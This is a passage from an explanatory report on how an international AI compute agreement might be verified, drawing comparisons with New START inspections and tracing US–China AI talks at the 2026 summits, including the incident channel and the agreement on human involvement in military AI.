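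A compute limit is closer to a limit on warheads, several of which can sit inside one missile. New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, some of which could confirm how many warheads a deployed missile carried. At that rate, visiting each of the 52 Chinese facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips once would take almost three years. An AI agreement would need more inspections, or sensors that keep working between visits.

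Wasil and colleagues suggest that countries could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and to exchange data, as the parties to START did. This idea transfers well from missile treaties to data centers. Analysts could then check outside estimates against official figures.

### US–China talks after the 2026 summits

The two governments are still far from an agreement of this kind. Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and both governments confirmed plans for a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical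 except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions data centers or limits on computing power.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The governments were still developing the channel on November 12. They also planned to share good practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Shared tests could eventually help check the last of Baker and colleagues' four claims, that models meet the agreed rules, but they would not help count chips.

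The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Estimates of computing capacity couldn't verify such a promise, because it concerns how armed forces make decisions, not how many chips they have.

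The United States issued its rule on China's use of chips in overseas data centers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, as Trump began his trip, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after the meeting, and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
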